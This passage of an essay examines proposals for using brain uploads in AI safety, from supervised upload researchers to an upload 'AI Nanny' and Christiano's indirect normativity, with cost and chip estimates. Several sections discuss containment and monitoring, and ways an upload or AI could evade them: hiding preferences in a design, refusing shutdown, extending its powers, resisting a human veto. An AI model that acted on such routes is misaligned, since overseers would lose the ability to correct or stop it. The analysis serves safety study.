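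Agreement among humans may also be too narrow a standard. Another commenter on Porter's post imagined that reptiles had built the first AI and filled the universe with reptile values forever. He thought that a universe filled with human values would hardly differ from this in the long view. So a goal can be fair to all humans and still depend on which species wrote it.

### Taking control away from people and machines

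In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) argues that extrapolated volition would be unethical even if it worked. He thinks the desire to shape one's own life is the core of being human, so a machine that decided humanity's fate would violate that desire no matter what it decided. He adds that fixing the goals of a self-modifying mind wrongs that mind, because it too should be free to form its own values.

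Yudkowsky had tried to answer the first complaint. He wanted the machine to provide something like emergency first aid, with people's ordinary votes gradually replacing its predictions as people became wiser. He also hoped it would not argue with anybody, since people should work out their own philosophies. This would leave much of daily life to them, but the machine would still decide when they were wise enough to vote, so Cortese's objection still partly holds.

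His second complaint is less convincing when it concerns a machine that does not yet exist. Any mind has to start with some values in order to judge new ones, and it cannot choose those first values for itself. If its makers give it none, it is not free to choose, because it has no basis for choosing. The complaint is much stronger when it concerns an existing person whose values engineers want to lock.

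Cortese would instead require an AI to raise human intelligence to its own level before each further improvement to itself, so that no one gets far ahead. He believes this avoids the need for a goal that lasts through many rounds of self-improvement. But his proposal needs such a goal too, because the AI would have to keep treating human improvement as a necessary step. Cortese concedes that people may have to change more slowly, because changing the brain too rapidly could break the continuity of their experience. Some people might not want enhancement at all, and forcing it on them would violate the self-determination he wants to protect.

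### Whether an upload could hold such a goal

Some human goals are already observer-independent. A woman who wants malaria to disappear wants the same thing as anyone else with that goal. But she also has wishes about her own life, and uploading would preserve them along with the rest of her character. Let G(w) be the good of everyone in world w, W(w, i) the personal good of agent i, and s the share of weight she gives to her own good:

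u(w, i) = (1 − s) G(w) + s W(w, i).

Copies of her would sometimes want different things unless s is zero. Suppose s is 0.01, G counts the people who survive, and W is 1 if she survives and 0 otherwise. She values her own survival at 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 and a stranger's at 0.99, so she would save herself over one stranger. She would die to save two strangers, since their survival is worth 1.98. She is remarkably altruistic, but her goal still fails the test, and a project that rejected her for this would probably have to reject every other candidate too.

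An altruistic wish can also contain self-regard. Yudkowsky said he had to give up his attachment to a dramatic future that would let him "play the hero". An upload whose goal is "that I save humanity", rather than the observer-independent "that humanity is saved", might refuse to give up power to somebody better. Testers could look for this by asking one copy to step aside for a more capable candidate and, if she refused, checking whether she would accept the same reasons from a rival.

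Even a person with a perfectly impartial goal might misjudge how to achieve it. Yudkowsky noted that people tend to judge what is good for the group in ways that benefit themselves. An upload could sincerely want the most suitable person to lead and wrongly conclude every time that she was the most suitable.

An upload whose goal is to do whatever she judges right faces a different problem. *Morality as Fixed Computation* compares two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, one is designed to find the sum and the other to find what it will itself display, so any answer the second gives is correct. The upload would resemble the second calculator. If her values drifted, her standard would drift with them, and she would always count as having succeeded. She would do better to aim at something fixed that she could be mistaken about, such as what people alive on a certain date would want if they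 were better informed.

Editing out her self-regard would carry the same risks as any other change to her motives, and den Otter would not have agreed to it anyway. He told Yudkowsky that it was prudent to keep one's ego until one was superintelligent enough to know whether it was useful.

An upload could instead build a separate machine with a goal that does not depend on who holds it. In March 2000, Yudkowsky suggested that the most rational course might be to write a Sysop and have it upgrade den Otter. He argued that whom a Sysop answers to does not affect whether it works, so anyone who could safely build one to serve himself could build one to protect humanity. If so, an upload who built a machine to serve only herself could not claim that a fairer one was too hard to build.

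By 2002, he wanted a friendly AI to be at least as good as any upload or society of uploads. An altruistic upload might help meet that standard, since she would have human moral feelings to draw on and could study a problem for longer than any living programmer. But she would still have her own wishes and blind spots when she designed the AI. Other people could ask whether they would accept the same method from an upload they disliked, and they could refuse to run her AI until they understood it. If she had trained it rather than written it line by line, they could read the goal she intended, but they would need other evidence that the AI had learned it.

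## Giving an upload a limited task

A project could put an upload to work without letting her govern anyone. She might do research, watch for dangerous AI, or serve as a machine's standard for what people value. These jobs differ in how much they would let her do in the world and in what would stop her from doing more.

### Uploads as researchers

Turchin, in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, credits Salamon and Shulman with the idea that researchers who care about safety could become uploads and solve the problems of safe AI before anyone builds general AI. In a cautious version, the uploads may read, think, run programs and write, but they may not enhance or copy themselves, or contact the outside world except through their supervisors. Once they have designed a safe goal system, perhaps something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition, they hand it over and their job ends. The operators enforce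 these limits by keeping the uploads on an isolated machine, reading whatever leaves it, and pausing any upload who tries to escape.

The plan is attractive because nobody edits the researchers' minds, and editing is the most likely way for an altruist to lose her altruism. In an online debate about letting good uploads improve themselves, one participant thought the uploads should obviously do the research and leave the self-improvement to a separate AI. Someone replied that the uploads should choose for themselves, which would remove the limit on their task.

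Experience would still change the researchers. A ten-year project at five times human speed would give each of them 50 years of experience. In a 2025 discussion of uploading, one commenter said his or her own values had shifted over ten years and expected a fast copy to diverge sooner, partly because conversations would bore it. The project could end each researcher's term after five years of experience, which would take one calendar year, and give her notes to a fresh copy.

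However, speed and isolation already give uploads a kind of power. Fast uploads would have five years to prepare an argument that their supervisors had one year to examine. After decades together on a closed machine, they might share convictions that nobody outside had challenged. They would also be writing the goal of a machine that could become more powerful than any government, so one misleading clause in their design could do more harm than an escape.

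Supervisors could check everything, at some cost in speed. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, argues that supervised emulations could still speed up research greatly, though waiting for humans would slow them down. Suppose that uploads run at s times human speed, and that people need c hours to check each hour's worth of work before the next can begin. The overall speed-up is then

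1 / (1/s + c).

If c is 0.1, uploads running at five times human speed finish the work 3.3 times as fast as people would. At 100 times human speed they finish it 9 times as fast, and no speed can raise the figure above 10.

### How many uploads the world's chips could run

The LessWrong memo's central estimate is that each upload running in real time would need 20,000 chips, which would limit the size of any research team. The table applies this estimate to a forecast of the number of AI chips in the world, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

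| End of year | AI chips in the world | Uploads if they used every chip | Uploads if they used 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

One percent of the 2027 chip stock would run 100 uploads if each needed only 10,000 chips, or 25 if each needed 40,000.

The memo's limit of about five times human speed comes from the time each update takes. The model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, which at five times human speed leaves 20 microseconds of real time for each update. The calculation takes about 11, and the chips can use the other 9 to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each update would have 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes.

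Fifty uploads at five times human speed would gain 250 years of experience in a calendar year, so they could do roughly the work of a research institute with 250 staff. At $2 an hour for each chip, they would cost

50 × 20,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $17.5 billion a year.

An hour of an upload's work would cost about $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for an experienced human.

A project should therefore leave most of the work to living people and AI systems rather than plan on large numbers of uploaded researchers. It should reserve uploads for problems that need one trusted person to think for a long time without a break. Engineers might try to make uploads cheaper to run by training a smaller network to imitate one. That could work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but training the network to imitate how a person's beliefs develop might take years of the full emulation's experience.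 The smaller network would also be a simulation of the person's behaviour rather than an emulation of their brain.

The price alone might not defeat the plan, since companies already spend far more than this on AI. Timing is a more serious problem. Non-human AI will probably arrive first, so uploaded researchers would likely be useful only during a long halt to AI development. Partly because of this timing problem, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that living researchers do the work by explaining how humans make decisions, improving that process by its own standards, and building the result into an AI. The essay points out that if they wanted an AI that was friendly to roundworms, they would start by studying how worms decide, not by uploading worms.

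### An upload as guardian

Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so somebody has to stop everyone from building one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny" to do this. By Turchin's account, Goertzel's nanny would be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, so its makers would have to solve the problem it was meant to postpone. Turchin would instead use an upload of roughly human intelligence. She would work through most of the world's computers, somewhat like an operating system, to find dangerous AI projects and terrorists and stop them in advance. She could run faster and in several copies but could not enhance herself.

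Turchin thinks this last limit would partly enforce itself. An upload might take up 10¹⁵ bytes, while her working memory would be no larger than anyone else's, so she could not understand her own workings well enough to redesign them. She might still improve herself by trial and error, which doesn't require that understanding. He also estimates that running her 1,000 times faster would improve her performance only by a factor of about log(1,000), which is three in base 10 or about seven with the natural logarithm. That seems low for a guardian, who often succeeds by acting first.

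For the other limits, Turchin would use narrow AI, programs that each do a particular job. They would record her thoughts, detect mental illness, reward useful behaviour, keep her emotions within bounds and prevent unauthorised copying. He believes she could not hide her thoughts, because they take the form of inner speech. But people do much of their thinking without words and often misjudge their own motives.

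The programs would also change the person they were guarding. If they calmed her whenever an injustice made her angry, she might come to judge injustice differently, and whoever set the rewards would gradually decide what she wanted. Turchin also proposes sealing her mind against reverse engineering once testing is over. Outsiders would then have to rely on the same programs to learn whether she had changed.

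He lists many ways a human could fail in this job. She might abuse her power, become depressed without a body or friends, feel like a slave, or refuse to be switched off when the work was done. He would train a volunteer for years in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, and she would have to accept both death in the scan and frequent restarts. He knows of nobody suitable and warns that a person who looks ideal could be a psychopath. The candidate who seems best out of many is probably one the judges have overrated. He would prefer a council to an "AI-president", but adds that many copies of one person might be enough, though those copies could not correct a fault in her character.

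A few uploads could not watch the whole world themselves. Suppose that 50 of them ran at five times human speed without rest, and each spent ten minutes of her own time on every alarm. They could review

50 × 5 × 6 × 24 = 36,000 alarms a day.

If the surveillance programs flagged one person in 100,000 each day, they would raise about 80,000 alarms a day. The programs would have to select which cases the guardians saw, so a fault in them could mislead even an honest guardian.

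Turchin himself thinks uploading is too far behind to come first. He thinks it more likely that an intelligence agency such as the American NSA will use narrow AI to gain control, though he considers that less moral. He also suggests replacing the upload with a simulation, made by modelling the brain's functions and adjusting the model until it behaves like a chosen person.

### Goertzel's growing AI and stable ruler

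In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) had already set out a choice between two kinds of AI, neither of them an upload. His "AI Buddha" would keep improving itself and try to increase happiness, choice and growth (the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe). When people's choices conflicted, it would favor the one that led to more happiness and growth. He admits that this does not guarantee humanity's survival.

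Goertzel's "AI Big Brother", which he also calls a Singularity Steward, would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would try to keep itself and humanity much as they are. It would prevent people from building dangerous technology and increase its intelligence only to counter an outside threat, such as an alien invasion. Its programming would forbid any move towards greater-than-human minds unless both it and the vast majority of people agreed. Goertzel thinks such an AI would be much easier to build than one that stays good while improving itself. But he accepts that it might scan people's brains for forbidden plans and forcibly alter the minds of rebellious researchers.

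Turchin's guardian would do the same job as the Steward, but she would be guided by human nature instead of a programmed goal of stability. A human might show more mercy, but she could also grow bored or ambitious, or decide that the world needed improving. The Steward's makers would have to give it the right goal from the start, and Goertzel feared that whichever political faction built the Steward would use it for its own ends. The owners of the computers running the guardian could also use her for theirs.

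Goertzel leaned towards the growing AI but wanted experiments first. Researchers would study simple self-modifying systems, explain the results to the public, and build the Steward if the risks of growth looked too great. He expected broad principles such as "choice" to survive repeated self-modification better than specific rules such as "don't kill humans". This was a guess, and a broad principle that lasted might still protect people less than a specific rule.

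### An emulated person as a reference for human values

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gives the emulated person no power to act at all. An AI would take its goal from what she would conclude if she could think for as long as she liked with the help of an unlimited computer. *Indirect decision theory* expresses the general idea with a function that can be written as

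U(w) = how good she would judge world w to be after ideal reflection.

The AI would then choose the action a with the highest expected value, E[U(w) | a].

It could do this without running the emulation in full, because a quantity can be defined exactly without anyone computing it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's goal to the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰). No computer could count them, but mathematicians know that roughly one in ln(x) of the numbers up to x is prime. Here ln(x) is 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.693, so about one number in 9 × 10²⁹ is prime. An AI might likewise be nearly certain that a decent person would condemn torture after a thousand years of thought, without simulating any of that thought.

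The AI might not need a scan. Christiano's method would start from recordings of a person's brain and define her as the program that best explains those recordings. But the best fit might be a simulation that reaches different conclusions than she would.

The definition allows the upload to judge but not to act in the world. It also gives the AI no way to send her messages, since an AI that could influence her might persuade her to approve whatever was easiest to achieve. This protection is incomplete, because she might decide to run a copy of the AI on her imaginary computer and so expose herself to its influence.

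Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. Commenters on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, his summary of the idea on LessWrong, objected that an AI that could not predict her conclusions well enough might seize enormous resources to calculate them, and might also do great damage before it knew what she valued.

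Another commenter imagined replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the original. The definition would still identify the same person, and people would still know that she would condemn torture, but the AI could not work this out from the code. An AI cannot always draw conclusions that seem obvious to people. Christiano suggested that the AI could watch people or ask them, though it would need some understanding of humans to know what to ask.

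The person's reflection could go wrong too. One critic compared it to locking someone in a box for life to answer a moral question. The critic expected her to become resentful or mentally ill, and perhaps to answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that she could use her computer to create a pleasant world and companions. But she might then enjoy herself and never finish reflecting, or change as she built a society around her. She could also conclude that selfishness is right and tell the AI to serve her and her companions instead of living people.

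Actually running her would test only a little of this. A century of thought at five times human speed would take 20 years and cost about $7 billion, and it would produce one answer from one person, possibly distorted by errors in the emulation. In a later version of the proposal, people instead live ordinary lives under an AI's protection and judge the futures open to them. These people should be easier for an AI to predict and are less likely to reach strange conclusions.

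### Alignment as a gradual upload

A 2025 essay on LessWrong goes further and treats alignment, or getting an AI to pursue a person's goals, as another way to upload that person. Its author is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the original person. He also suspects that an AI more intelligent than a person could hardly serve her well without containing something like an emulation of her.

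He would train a network from scratch to predict what a person does next, using recordings of her brain to make this easier. The recordings would gradually become more out of date, so the network would have to learn how she decides instead of reading off a decision she had already made. The hope is that it would end up reproducing her thinking, but a network can also predict what someone does by other means.

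Unlike Christiano's imaginary thinker, this emulation would run and act. The author expects such systems to be less efficient than ordinary AI, so he hopes governments will pause more dangerous work. He also thinks an emulation would become less like the original person unless it kept studying her. Once the method was well tested, he would upload more than ten people, and he expects them to restrain any of their number who turned out to be cruel.

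One reader feared that some uploads would do terrible things with the resources of whole stars. She also questioned whether only an emulation can hold a person's values. If there are correct ways to turn confused feelings into consistent preferences, she argued, a machine might apply them better than she could. The author replied that the project could choose the first uploads for their skill in philosophy, and the reader answered that this would over-represent atheists. The author added that if he were among the first, he would try to upload many others and would not become sole ruler, though other people would have to trust him to do so.

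### If the upload decides her limits are a mistake

Any upload who thinks for long enough may come to believe that her limits are wrong, and she may be right.

| Role | How she could act on that belief | What other people could do | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Refuse to finish, or hide her own preferences in the design | Pause her, restart an earlier copy or reject the design | Some or all of the research |
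| Guardian | Use her control of computers to extend her powers | Adjust her mind, outvote her or switch her off | The protection she provides |
| Reference | She cannot act, but the AI follows the conclusion it predicts | Refuse to start the AI | Possibly everything, if the AI has already started |

The researcher is the easiest to overrule, because the world does not depend on her from day to day. Her supervisors could also learn from the disagreement by restarting several researchers from earlier saves, telling them nothing about it, and seeing whether they reach the same view. Agreement among people with very different backgrounds would be a reason to reconsider the limit. The main danger is that a researcher hides her objection and acts on it through a design too difficult for her supervisors to check.

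A guardian's objection would be harder to handle. If her supervisors switched her off, somebody could start building the AI she had been preventing, so the supervisors would be tempted to give in. Turchin's programs could calm her until she stopped objecting, but that would silence her whether or not she was right. Several guardians with separate controls would be safer, because the project could suspend one and keep the others working.

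In Christiano's proposal, the emulated person would have nothing to rebel against, because the AI would adopt as its goal whatever it predicted she would eventually conclude, even if she rejected some protection for living people. Nobody could show her what she had overlooked, because she would exist only as a definition. A human veto would help only if people used it before the AI became too powerful to stop, and if the AI's goal gave it no reason to resist.
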